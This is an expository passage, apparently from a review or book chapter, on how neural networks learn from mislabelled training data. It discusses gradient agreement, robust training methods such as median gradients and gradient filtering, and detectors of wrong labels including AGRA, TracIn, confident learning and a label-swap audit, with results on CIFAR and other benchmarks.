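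With many classes, the wrong labels for a given class can scatter across several others, which is impossible with two. In an extreme test of such scattered errors, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled handwritten digits from MNIST and added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each. A convolutional network trained on the result still classified 91% of the test digits correctly.

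The vector p − y from the last-layer gradient shows how this is possible. If the model initially gives each digit probability 0.1, a correct label makes this vector −0.9 at the true class and 0.1 elsewhere. Suppose there are 101 copies of an image, one labelled correctly and 100 labelled at random. About eleven carry the true label and about ten carry each of the others. The average of p − y is then 0.1 − 11/101 = −0.0089 at the true class and 0.1 − 10/101 = 0.00099 elsewhere. This is the correct label's vector divided by 101, so the random labels make the average gradient much smaller but don't change its direction.

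The cancellation is only approximate in a finite batch, which fits the observation by Rolnick and colleagues that larger batches made training more robust. Training also requires a large absolute number of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

So the correct label must be the most common one, but it need not be in the majority. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by adding 20 noisy labels for each correct one and gradually concentrating them on particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, and then it dropped. Favouring a wrong class that networks easily confuse with the true class, rather than some other wrong class, made little difference.

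Not all correct labels share patterns with others, so a correct label on an unusual photograph can look much like an error. Chatterjee and Zielinski assembled two sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, one that ResNet-50 reliably learns early and one that it reliably learns late. Coherence was much lower in the late set, even though they had not corrupted any labels. When they trained the network on a single image at a time, images from both sets took about the same number of steps to fit. An image is therefore slow to learn mainly because it has little in common with the rest of the training set. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues likewise observe that networks learn their most memorized examples later than the others, and they describe these examples as underrepresented and hard, not as mislabelled.

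Random errors also agree with each other to some extent. Test accuracy tends to fall as a network fits the corrupted examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that these examples retain some coherence, so what the network learns from them carries over to new images.

### Which examples dominate the gradient

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that correct labels dominate at first in a simple case. The inputs come from two clouds of points centred on v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1, and each input's cloud determines its true label. A random label replaces each true label with probability Δ, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The model is a linear classifier with the softmax loss. The theorem requires sufficiently tight clouds and slightly fewer input dimensions than examples. Training goes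 through two phases with a probability that approaches 1 as the numbers of dimensions and examples grow.

At the start, p − y has about the same size for every example. Most labels are correct, so the mean gradient points roughly along v, and the classifier begins to predict the true labels even for mislabeled examples. Then p − y shrinks for the correctly labeled examples and grows for the mislabeled ones. The mislabeled examples eventually contribute most of the gradient, and the classifier fits all of their wrong labels. It can do this because in high dimensions there are enough directions perpendicular to v to fit the wrong labels one by one.

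A 34-layer network behaved the same way on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. It first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later switched to the wrong label. Liu, Razavian and colleagues built a training method on this observation. It adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the model's earlier predictions, which keeps the gradients of correctly labelled examples from vanishing and offsets those of mislabelled ones. The method relies on the early predictions being mostly right. If the label errors followed a rule that the model learned early, the term would probably reinforce them.

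Chatterjee measured how much correct and corrupted examples each contributed to the fall in loss at each training step on handwritten digits. When 25% or 50% of the digits had random labels, the correct examples contributed more for only the first few steps before the corrupted ones overtook them. At 75%, the corrupted examples contributed more throughout because there were so many of them. The estimates came from 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights, and Chatterjee considered the per-example difference between the two groups in the first ten steps suggestive but not overwhelming.

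In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples during training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. The network learned the wrong labels mainly between epochs 10 and 30. For most of that period, the cosine between the two groups' mean gradients was below −0.75 in every layer. Throughout training, the summed gradient of the mislabelled examples was about as long as that of the correct ones, although there were nine times as many correct examples. Even with only 1% of the labels wrong, it was only slightly shorter. Correct examples therefore dominate for a short time at most.

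We can learn less about single labels from the cosine between group means than it seems. In the ten-example case, the mean pushes of the flipped and correct examples have a cosine of −0.77, but the pushes of one flipped example and one correct example have a cosine of only −0.5. The means are more strongly opposed because averaging removes most of the private features. In a real network, group means can be strongly opposed even when the gradients of individual examples are almost perpendicular. Computing the group means also requires knowing already which labels are wrong.

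Part of the result also follows from arithmetic. When the total gradient is close to zero, any two groups that together make up the training set have nearly opposite gradients of nearly equal length. Maini and colleagues found that the total gradient was much shorter than that of either group. The length of the opposing gradients is therefore stronger evidence of a conflict between right and wrong labels than the angle between them.

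They found the same pattern without adding any label errors, when they compared typical images with atypical ones. An atypical image is one that models tend to get wrong unless it is in the training set. There were far fewer atypical images, but their summed gradient was about as long as that of the typical images. Gradient length therefore has the same weakness as coherence, in that unusual images with correct labels resemble mislabelled ones.

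### Removing directions that few examples share

The measurements so far are correlations, but several groups have also tried suppressing the directions that only one or a few examples support. If a network fits scattered errors through those directions, suppressing them should prevent it from memorizing the errors while preserving most of what it learns from correct labels.

Chatterjee's method, winsorized gradient descent, limits extreme gradient values separately for each parameter. For a given parameter, it sorts the gradient entries of all examples in the batch, raises those below the c-th percentile to that percentile, lowers those above the (100 − c)-th percentile to that percentile, and averages the results. With c = 0 this is ordinary gradient descent, and with c = 50 it uses the median. In the ten-example case, the median push is 1 on the quality feature, since eight of the ten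 entries are 1, and 0 on every private feature, so the flipped labels have no effect. If the annotator had flipped six labels, the median on the quality feature would have been −1, and the correct labels would have had no effect.

Chatterjee tested the method on MNIST with random labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training digits, using batches of 100. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so 77.5% of the labels were correct in the 25% case. Ordinary training fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. When the method clipped at least the two highest and two lowest entries for each parameter, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew more slowly. With strong clipping, however, accuracy on both sets peaked and then declined.

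Winsorizing requires a separate gradient for every example, which is impractical for large networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore split each batch into three micro-batches, averaged the gradients within each, and took the median of the three averages for every parameter. A direction that is strong in only one micro-batch then has little effect. They tested this with ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which random pixels replaced half of the training images. With ordinary averaging, the network fitted both the real and the random images, and the gap between training and test accuracy was 77.1 percentage points. With the median, it learned the real images but not the random ones, and the gap was 25.9 points. The network trained with the median learned nothing when all the images were random.

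The experiment did not change any labels, so it is only indirect evidence about label errors. Mislabelled photographs have more in common with other images than random pixels do, so their gradients may be harder to suppress. The median narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by preventing memorization, but it hardly changed how well the network classified new images. Averaging reached 100% training accuracy, so its test accuracy must have been about 23%. With the median, training accuracy stayed below 50%, so test accuracy cannot have been much above 24%.

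Maini and colleagues tested the role of private features by giving each training example a few neurons that were active only when the network trained on that example, alongside other neurons that were always active. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, then switched off the example-specific neurons. The share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images fell only from 99.9% to 90.8%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled in the original dataset. This is good evidence that networks can fit scattered errors almost entirely through private features if the architecture provides them.

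Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, instead discard whole micro-batches whose gradients disagree. Their method, gradient agreement filtering, starts with one randomly chosen micro-batch's gradient and adds each of the others only if its cosine with the running sum is high enough. If none qualifies, the method skips the training step. Their main experiments used two micro-batches of 100 images, so a step went ahead only if the two gradients agreed. With noisy labels, the best threshold was a cosine of just 0.03.

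Even this weak requirement made a large difference on CIFAR-100 with randomly flipped labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, an 18-layer network reached 54% validation accuracy with the filter and 40% with ordinary averaging. With 60% flipped, accuracy was 39% with the filter and 20% without it, and with 75% flipped, it was 13% and 11%. Without added noise, the filter gained only 0.2 points. The filter needs enough agreement between batches to work, which may be why it helped so little with 75% flipped.

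Chaubard and colleagues also tested the filter on a version of CIFAR-100 labeled by crowd workers, in which 40.2% of the labels are wrong. The filter raised the accuracy of a 34-layer network from 52.1% to 61.4%, a gain of 9 points. The smaller network gained 15 points with 40% random flips. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the smaller gain on crowd-worker labels is consistent with human errors agreeing with one another more than random flips do.

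The filter accepts or rejects each micro-batch of 100 images as a whole, so it does not identify wrong labels. With 60% of the labels flipped, every micro-batch contains about 60 errors. The filter still improves training because correct labels produce some agreement between micro-batches, while random errors produce almost none. Errors that recur in both micro-batches would pass through the filter, as they would through a median.

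### When the model learns wrong labels first

The order of learning is reversed in modular addition, a well-studied task. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. Half of the 12,769 possible sums served as training data. Liu and Lu replaced a share of the training answers with random wrong ones and used every training example at each step. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with four different optimizers, and the difference was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

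Liu and Lu explain the result by comparing how much an average example in each group benefits from a step. Let G_c be the sum of the gradients of the N_c correct examples and G_n the sum for the N_n noisy ones. A small step of size η against G_c + G_n lowers the loss per example by η times

s_c = G_c·(G_c + G_n) / N_c for correct labels
s_n = G_n·(G_c + G_n) / N_n for wrong labels

They found that G_c and G_n partly opposed each other at the start of training, but s_c and s_n were both positive, and s_n was larger. They attribute this to the small size of the noisy group, which lets each member receive a stronger push. Full-batch training repeats this push at every step. With small batches, the effect weakens or disappears because each batch contains different wrong labels, and a step that helps to memorize those in one batch usually doesn't help with those in the next.

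Group size cannot be the whole explanation, though. If all gradients were perpendicular and equally long, s_c and s_n would be equal regardless of group size. When correct examples share a pattern, the squared length of G_c grows roughly with the square of N_c, and s_c becomes much larger than s_n. So something must prevent the number of correct examples from raising s_c in this way.

The structure of the task suggests an explanation. Sums that share a number look similar to an untrained network, but their correct answers always differ. For example, 3 + 5 is 8 and 3 + 6 is 9. Correctly labelled examples with similar inputs therefore never support each other's labels. A random wrong label sometimes gets such support. If the training set gives 8 as the answer to 3 + 6, that label matches the correct one for 3 + 5. Wrong labels can get this support more often when most other labels are correct,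 and correct labels then rarely get it from wrong ones, which fits the larger difference at low noise. On this account, the counterexample arises because correct labels do not share patterns that the network can use early on, so a detector that treated slow learning as a sign of error would flag correct sums.

Liu and Lu report a similar reversal on MNIST, but their figures do not show that the network learned wrong labels first, because it started out worse than chance on the true digits. After one epoch with 5% wrong labels, its predictions matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. If the network had learned nothing from the wrong labels and was equally poor at recognising the true digit in both groups, it would miss the true digit 97.14% of the time. A wrong label chosen at random with equal probability from the other nine digits would match its prediction in a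 ninth of those cases, or 10.8%. The same calculation for the second epoch, when accuracy on correct labels had reached 46.29%, gives 6.0%, and the reported figure is 6.47%. With 20% wrong labels, the predicted and reported figures are even closer.

In modular addition, the correct labels do share a pattern, but the network learns it late, and memorized errors obscure it. Networks trained on clean data solve the task with neurons whose weights rise and fall periodically as the input numbers increase. Liu and Lu took networks trained with wrong labels and kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even with 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered networks answered nearly all new sums correctly. But Liu and Lu had to know the form of the correct rule to build this filter. A more general method, which selected whole neurons by the strength of their weights, recovered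 much less.

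## Finding single wrong labels without trusted data

Most of the experiments so far compared groups of examples whose labels the researchers had corrupted themselves. A detector has to score every training example without a record of which labels are wrong, using the examples, their observed labels and a model trained on them. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, which are just as useful for describing detectors. Whoever trained a model can usually run the training again. Others may have checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and many people have only the finished model. The level of access matters because a wrong label is much easier to recognise before the model has fitted it.

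### Comparing an example with a batch

The most direct use of gradient agreement comes from Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*. Their method, AGRA, works during training and handles each batch as follows:

1. Draw a second batch of the same size from the same training set and compute its average gradient G.
2. For each example i in the first batch, compute the cosine s_i = (g_i·G) / (‖g_i‖ ‖G‖).
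3. Leave example i out of this training step if s_i ≤ 0.
4. Update the model with the examples that remain.

An example that AGRA leaves out can return in the next epoch. In an optional variant, the method also computes the cosine under one alternative label, such as "not spam", and switches to that label if its cosine is positive and higher than the original label's. If some classes are rare, the second batch can include them more often. Otherwise G would come almost entirely from common classes, and the gradients of rare-class examples might disagree with it.

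AGRA relies on most labels in the second batch being right. In the ten-example case of the previous section, it would drop the flipped labels as long as they were a minority, and otherwise the correct ones. Deep networks add another difficulty because gradients from different examples agree so weakly. In the ResNet-50 measurements on ImageNet, the average cosine between two images' gradients peaked at about 0.0008. If all gradients have the same length, the expected cosine between one image's gradient and the mean gradient of 128 others is then only about 0.009, so the sign of s_i could easily be due to chance.

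Sedova and colleagues did not face this difficulty, because they trained logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, on fixed features such as word frequencies. In five of their datasets, keyword rules and similar heuristics had labelled the text, and 19% to 51% of the labels were wrong. AGRA raised the average score on these datasets from 60.4 to 67.7, while training on the correct labels gave 83.1. The score is accuracy for some datasets and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the others.

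AGRA can improve training without reliably finding the wrong labels, because a negative cosine shows only that an example would work against the current update. Sedova and colleagues checked AGRA's decisions against the true labels on a dataset of YouTube comments. It kept many mislabelled comments and removed many correctly labelled ones, and in some batches these mistakes outnumbered the right decisions. Yet two of the four versions they checked produced better classifiers than every rival method, and the other two tied with one rival and beat the rest. They explain this with a film review that calls the film "by no means great" but is labelled "positive". The label is wrong, but a model that knows nothing about language can still learn from it that "great" is a positive word.

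### Gradient length and self-influence

Other detectors use only the example's own gradient. The simplest score is its length, the gradient norm ‖g_i‖. Its square is the self-influence, g_i·g_i, so called because a short step of size η on example i lowers the loss on that same example by about η‖g_i‖². TracIn, the method of *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds this quantity up over several checkpoints:

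TracIn_i = Σ_t η_t ‖g_i(w_t)‖²

where w_t are the parameters at checkpoint t and η_t is the learning rate at that time. A high total counts as a sign of a wrong label. The usual reasoning, which George and colleagues summarise in their survey, is that a typical example gets help from similar examples with the same label, whereas a mislabelled one has to rely on itself.

But no other example appears in the formula, so the rest of the training set affects self-influence only through the model's predictions. For the last layer, self-influence is ‖p − y‖² times the squared length of the feature vector. In the earlier example with photographs of cats, the first factor was 0.009 for one labelled "cat" and 1.81 for one labelled "dog". The mislabelled photograph stands out because the model has learned from other photographs what cats look like. Self-influence therefore measures disagreement between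 a label and the model, much as the loss does, and does not compare gradient directions.

A less common approach is to rank examples by the distance between the actual gradient and one predicted without using the label (Harutyunyan, 2023, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*).

### Rivals that use no gradients

Several popular scores, including the loss and the margin, can be computed from the model's outputs alone. The margin is the model's score for the observed label minus its highest score for any other class. A well-known detector called Area Under the Margin averages the margin over the epochs of training, so it also requires records from the whole training run.

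Confident learning takes more computation and needs access to the training procedure, which it runs several times. It splits the training set into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no prediction comes from a model that has fitted the label in question. From the predicted probabilities, it estimates how many examples of each class carry each wrong label, such as how many foxes are labelled "dog", and then flags the least plausible labels.

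George and colleagues compared about ten detectors, including AGRA, TracIn and confident learning, on 19 text and tabular datasets, using linear models and ensembles of decision trees. In one test, they took the 10% of examples that each detector scored as least trustworthy, replaced their labels with the correct ones, and trained a new classifier. AGRA performed well most consistently, but the results overlapped too much for the team to declare a clear winner.

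In a second test, they removed the least trusted examples instead, and the lack of trusted data became a serious problem. Choosing how many examples to remove usually means trying several cut-offs and comparing the resulting classifiers on a validation set. Removal improved the classifier in most cases when the validation labels were correct, but brought no improvement when they contained the same kinds of error as the training labels. With those flawed validation labels, the best choice often appeared to be removing nothing, because a classifier that has learned the errors looks accurate on a validation set that shares them.

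*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with three kinds of artificial error and one set of human labels. All methods started from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. TracIn had a higher F1 than confident learning in six of the eight settings and took 10 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for confident learning. The difference in F1 was largest with 60% random flips on CIFAR-10, where TracIn scored 0.970 and confident learning 0.765. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that the models used for confident learning had overfitted the wrong labels.

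TracIn produces a ranking without a cut-off, so for this comparison the researchers took one from confident learning, and they note that TracIn's results are sensitive to this choice. They also relied on some trusted data, because they decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on validation images with correct labels. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, the best detector flagged an image whenever CLIP matched it to a class name different from its label, and it did not learn from the observed labels.

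### Why most scores fade

Stopping training early helps considerably. Suppose training continues until the model gives the mislabelled cat probability 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each other class. Then ‖p − y‖² is 0.009, and this value, the loss and the margin are all the same as for a correctly labelled cat. Any score that measures how well the final model fits the observed label loses its signal in this way.

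Wei and colleagues give another reason to expect the decline. They show that the dot product of two gradients at the final parameters approximates how leaving out an example would change further training, not what the example contributed earlier. When a model already fits a wrong label, further training on that label changes the model little, even if the label made the model much worse earlier in training. TracIn avoids this problem by including early checkpoints, and confident learning avoids it by using models that never trained on the label.

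The decline was large when Li, Fan and colleagues trained a vision transformer on a set of human CIFAR-10 labels, about 40% of them wrong (*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, 2026). After two epochs, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.980. After 40 epochs, the model predicted nearly all of the wrong labels, and the AUC was 0.757. Over the same period, the share of examples on which the prediction differed from the label fell from 39.5% to 0.6%.

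### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues propose a detector for exactly this case, in which someone has the training set and a finished model that has fitted its wrong labels. It rests on the profile of absolute gradient values that the same group had earlier used to study generalization. Let g_i(y) be the gradient of example i if its label were y. Its gradient allocation is

q_i(y) = |g_i(y)| / (sum of the entries of |g_i(y)|)

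where |·| takes the absolute value of every entry. A gradient of (3, −1, 0, 0) has the allocation (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), and so does a gradient of (−0.03, 0.01, 0, 0). The allocation records which parameters the example would change and in what proportion, but not by how much or in which direction. In the vision transformer, the gradients cover about 2.95 million parameters in the last four of its blocks, as the repeated groups of layers are called, and exclude the final classification layer.

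The audit then takes four steps:

1. For each class c, average the allocations of all examples with observed label c. This gives the class mean μ_c.
2. For each example, compute how much better its allocation fits its own class than any other. This is the allocation margin, m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − max over c ≠ y of cos(q_i(y), μ_c). An example does not count towards the mean of its own class here.
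3. Note the closest other class, a_i, and compute the allocation again as if a_i were the label.
4. Flag the example if m_i(a_i) > m_i(y_i), and propose a_i as the correct label.

Step 4 needs no threshold because it compares two numbers for the same example. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". In each layer, its gradient combines the layer's input, which comes from the picture, with an error signal, which comes from the label. The gradient doesn't match those of dogs, because their inputs are different, or those of other cats, because their error signals are different. With the label "cat", both the input and the error signal match those of other cats.

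Dividing by the sum of the entries is meant to protect this pattern from fitting, and the proof takes one line. Write z_c for the model's score for class c, p_c for its probability, and [c = y] for a number that is 1 if c is the label and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

g(y) = Σ_c (p_c − [c = y]) ∇z_c = −(1 − p_y) × (∇z_y − Σ_{c≠y} r_c ∇z_c)

where r_c = p_c/(1 − p_y) is class c's share of the probability that the label does not get. The factor 1 − p_y multiplies every entry, so it cancels in the allocation. If p_y rises from 0.9 to 0.999 and nothing else changes, the gradient becomes 100 times shorter, but its allocation stays the same. Under the alternative label the gradient does not even become short, because the model gives that label almost no probability.

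The proof removes only one obstacle, by showing that a factor cancels, and the same factor cancels in an ordinary cosine. Training also changes the shares r_c and the gradients ∇z_c, so the allocation of a fitted example could still shift towards the class of its wrong label. Experiments are needed to determine whether the remaining pattern still points to the true class.

### Results on fitted models

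Li and colleagues tested the audit on 11 sets of noisy image labels. These include human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, labels randomly flipped at rates of 20% to 60%, and labels for food photographs that came from the web searches that found them. They fine-tuned a vision transformer and a convolutional network on each set, giving 22 image settings with five training runs each. Training lasted 40 epochs in most settings, well past the peak in test accuracy, and by the end the models had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. They also tested the audit on nine text settings, which cover three language models and four classification tasks.

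The table gives the mean AUC of each score. The feature margin is the margin from step 2, computed from the final feature vectors instead of the allocations. The neighbour vote uses the same feature vectors to find an example's ten nearest neighbours, and is the share of them that have a different label from the example.

| Score | Requires | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | final model | 0.949 | 0.723 |
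| Feature margin | final model | 0.888 | 0.578 |
| Loss | final model | 0.838 | 0.564 |
| Gradient norm | final model | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Self-influence | final model | 0.827 | 0.556 |
| Neighbour vote | final model | 0.733 | 0.534 |
| TracIn | checkpoints | 0.935 | 0.760 |

Among the scores that need only the final model, the audit ranked first in all 31 settings. The loss, the gradient norm and self-influence performed almost equally, as expected, since all three measure how well the model fits the label. On text, these three scores were not far above chance, and the audit was much weaker than on images.

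TracIn's results do not differ significantly from the audit's on either kind of data. TracIn did better in nine of the 22 image settings, and all nine had human or web labels. The plain loss after two epochs is even simpler to use, and it had a higher AUC than the audit of the final model in seven of the eight settings for which Li and colleagues report both. In the eighth, the loss scored 0.992 and the audit 0.995. Running the audit on the early model raised the AUC only slightly in most cases. Anyone who trains a model can therefore find scattered errors about as well with the loss, if they save a checkpoint early enough, so the audit is useful mainly to people who receive a model after training.

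Confident learning ranked labels about as well as the audit, with a mean AUC of 0.969 against the audit's 0.958 over the 11 vision transformer settings. It needed four extra training runs and took about 23 minutes on CIFAR, while the audit of 5,000 images took 14 seconds. The audit had higher precision, 0.94 against 0.85, but flagged fewer of the wrong labels. Among the wrong labels it could check, the audit proposed the true class for 39% to 93%, depending on the setting. The nearest other class by final features was the true class at most 8% of the time.

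All of the networks had been trained on other data before they were given the noisy labels. The image networks had been trained on ImageNet, whose labels are mostly correct and include many kinds of cats and dogs. The audit needs no trusted labels for the task at hand, but it does benefit from what the networks learned from these earlier labels. It might do worse on a network trained only on the noisy labels.

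### Counting and removing errors

The share of examples that the audit flags also serves as an estimate of the noise rate ρ. How good an estimate it is depends on the precision P and recall R of the flags:

flagged share = ρ × R/P

On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, 39.4% of the audited labels were wrong. The audit of the final vision transformer had a recall of 0.716 and a precision of 0.973, so it flagged only about 29% of the labels. Before the model had fitted the wrong labels, the audit missed nearly as many wrong labels as it flagged correct ones. After two epochs, the share of labels it flagged was within 1.5 percentage points of the share that were wrong at every noise level on CIFAR-10.

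After fitting, recall usually falls well below precision, and the share of examples flagged becomes a lower bound on the share with wrong labels. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the flagged share was 54% to 96% of the true rate. The final models flagged at most 1.0% of examples on correctly labelled CIFAR data, so a high count is good evidence of errors. A low count is much less informative, because on text the flagged share fell to between 1% and 12% in most settings even though nearly 40% of the labels were wrong.

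The bound is not guaranteed to hold, however. On photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels randomly flipped, the audit flagged 42.5% of the labels, with a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.916. Without the true labels, one cannot calculate recall or precision, and so cannot check whether the bound holds.

Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained each model from the same starting point. Test accuracy rose in all 22 image settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 60% random flips, it rose from 48.1% to 94.7%. Removing equally many random examples changed accuracy by less than two points, so the gain did not come from the smaller training set. Over the 11 vision transformer settings, average accuracy was 90.2% after removing the examples flagged by the audit, 90.3% after confident learning and 85.8% after removing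 the examples with the highest final loss.

The original models were trained past their best point, so these gains look larger than they would against models stopped at that point. The comparison between removal methods does not have this weakness, because every retrained model used the same number of epochs. The audit also supplies its own cut-off, which answers part of the concern George and colleagues raised about cut-offs.

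### Position instead of direction

One of the audit's control experiments suggests that its success depends on discarding the signs of the gradient entries, so it is not clear evidence for gradient agreement. For the vision transformer on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, the full audit had an AUC of 0.965. When Li and colleagues kept the signs and normalised the gradients in the same way, the AUC fell to 0.765, barely above the 0.757 achieved using the loss. When they used absolute values without normalisation, it was 0.784, perhaps because the class means then depend mostly on the few examples with large gradients. They ran this experiment in only one setting, but the difference is large.

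The last-layer formula offers a possible explanation. Suppose the model has fitted a cat labelled "dog", and nearly all of the remaining probability is on "cat". Up to scale, p − y is then about −1 at "dog" and +1 at "cat". For a correctly labelled cat whose remaining probability is on "dog", the signs are reversed. If the two photographs have similar features, their gradients point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine close to −1. A comparison of directions would therefore make "cat" look like the least suitable class for the mislabelled photograph, and step 3 would propose another class. With absolute values, p − y is the same for both photographs up to scale, so the comparison depends on their features, and strongly opposed gradients along the same parameters become evidence that two examples belong to the same class.

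That explanation works only if the features still show a cat. Once the model has fitted the wrong label, the features in the last layer no longer do, and an audit using only that layer had an AUC of 0.618. The AUC was 0.919 using only the last block of the network and 0.965 using the last four. Adding earlier blocks made almost no difference. Fitting a wrong label apparently changes the final features far more than the inputs to earlier layers.

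Using absolute values has a drawback when there are only two classes, because switching the label reverses the gradient and changes its length but leaves the allocation the same. Relabelling in step 3 therefore adds nothing, and the audit only checks which class mean the example resembles more. With ten classes, the comparison after relabelling can be essential. When Li and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 with 58% random flips after two epochs of training, counting negative margins under the observed label gave an estimated noise rate of 4%, while the full test gave 59%. On text, the mean AUC was 0.68 for tasks with two classes and 0.76 for those with three or four, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

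Comparing allocations works even less well for preference data. Suppose we sort comparisons into two classes, according to whether the rater chose the first or the second answer on the screen. The gradient of the reward model's loss is a multiple of the difference between the gradients of the two scores, so its allocation is the same whichever answer the rater chose. If the answers appear in random order, both classes also have the same average allocation, apart from chance differences. The audit would then compare each example with two nearly identical means, and its flags would be little better than guesses. The rater's choice affects only the sign of the gradient and, through the loss, its length. Allocation includes neither, so a detector of wrong preferences has to compare gradient directions.

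## Errors that depend on the input

Scattered errors can fall on any image of a class, but people make most of their mistakes on particular images. To describe this, let i be the true label, j the observed label and x the input, and write

T_ij(x) = P(observed label = j | true label = i, input = x)

With ten classes, T(x) is a ten-by-ten table in which each row sums to 1. The table is the same for every input under class-conditional noise and changes with x under instance-dependent noise.

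When errors depend on the input, a class with a low overall error rate can still have a high error rate on some of its images. Suppose 400 clear and 100 dark photographs show cats, and annotators label 20 of the clear ones and 60 of the dark ones "dog". Overall, 16% of the labels are wrong, but among the dark photographs 60% are wrong. At the start of training, suppose the model gives each of ten classes probability 0.1, and we average the vector p − y from the last-layer gradient over the dark photographs. The dot product of this average with the vector for a single dark photograph is 0.50 if the photograph is labeled "dog" and 0.30 if it is labeled "cat". Among the dark photographs, a score based on gradient agreement would therefore rank the wrong labels as more trustworthy than the correct ones. Including the clear photographs can correct this only if the model's features are similar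 for dark and clear photographs of cats.

In *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) link the behaviour of networks on data with instance-dependent noise to coherent gradients. They argue that a network receives more correct than incorrect information when T_ii(x) > T_ij(x), meaning the true label is more likely than any particular wrong one. Instance-dependent noise can meet this condition for most images and violate it for the rest, whereas symmetric noise meets it for every input or for none.

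### How people and web pages mislabel images

The human labels for CIFAR in the previous section come from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, for a base pay of three cents per ten images. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. The noisiest set is deliberately difficult. It uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong.

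These figures suggest that the errors cluster on certain images. If every image had been equally easy to mislabel, all three workers would have been right on about 56% of the images, but they were all right on 59.8%. They gave the same label to 60.3%, so all three chose the same wrong label on about 240 images, and a vote among them could not reveal those errors.

Some of the clustering could arise because cats are harder to recognise than ships, which would still be class-conditional noise. Wei and colleagues therefore looked within classes. They divided each class into five clusters of similar images and counted how often each cluster received each label. They did the same for artificial errors with the same class-to-class rates. Within a class, the clusters received each label at nearly equal rates under the artificial errors, but at clearly different rates under the human labels. A statistical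 test gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. That value is too low because the test counts ten altered copies of the same images as separate evidence, but the differences between clusters are visible without the test.

CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are ambiguous to anyone. Workers also confuse similar classes. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image and 40.2% of the labels are wrong, workers mistook about a fifth of the snakes and worms for each other. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. Other labels count as errors because they name something else in the picture. When a man holds up a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tend to choose "man".

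Web labels go wrong for different reasons, because a program typically collects the images by matching the surrounding text to a class name, and nobody checks the picture. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had three to five people check each of 212,588 images from Google's image search. They describe the mislabelled images as more similar to correct examples than images with randomly flipped labels are. Mislabelled web images can also show things outside the list of classes. No label on the list would then be right, so a detector can only suggest removing the image.

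### Training on human and web errors

Human errors lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more than artificial errors with the same class-to-class rates. Wei and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on the original labels, and it classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. With the noisiest human labels its accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 86.7% with the matching artificial errors. With one worker's labels it was 85.0%, compared with 91.0% with the matching artificial errors. On CIFAR-100 the difference was only 1.2 points.

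The network also memorized wrong human labels more easily than artificial ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to mislabel misleading images. They count an image as memorized when the network gives some class a probability above 95%. This measures how confidently the network fits the image, but does not show whether it relied on features peculiar to that image. If similar images have the same wrong label, learning one helps the network fit the others, so it is generalizing the error. The loss in test accuracy fits this explanation.

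Early-learning regularization, which rewards agreement with a model's own earlier predictions, is an exception to the pattern. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, it did 1.6 points better with human errors than with artificial ones. The early predictions were apparently still useful.

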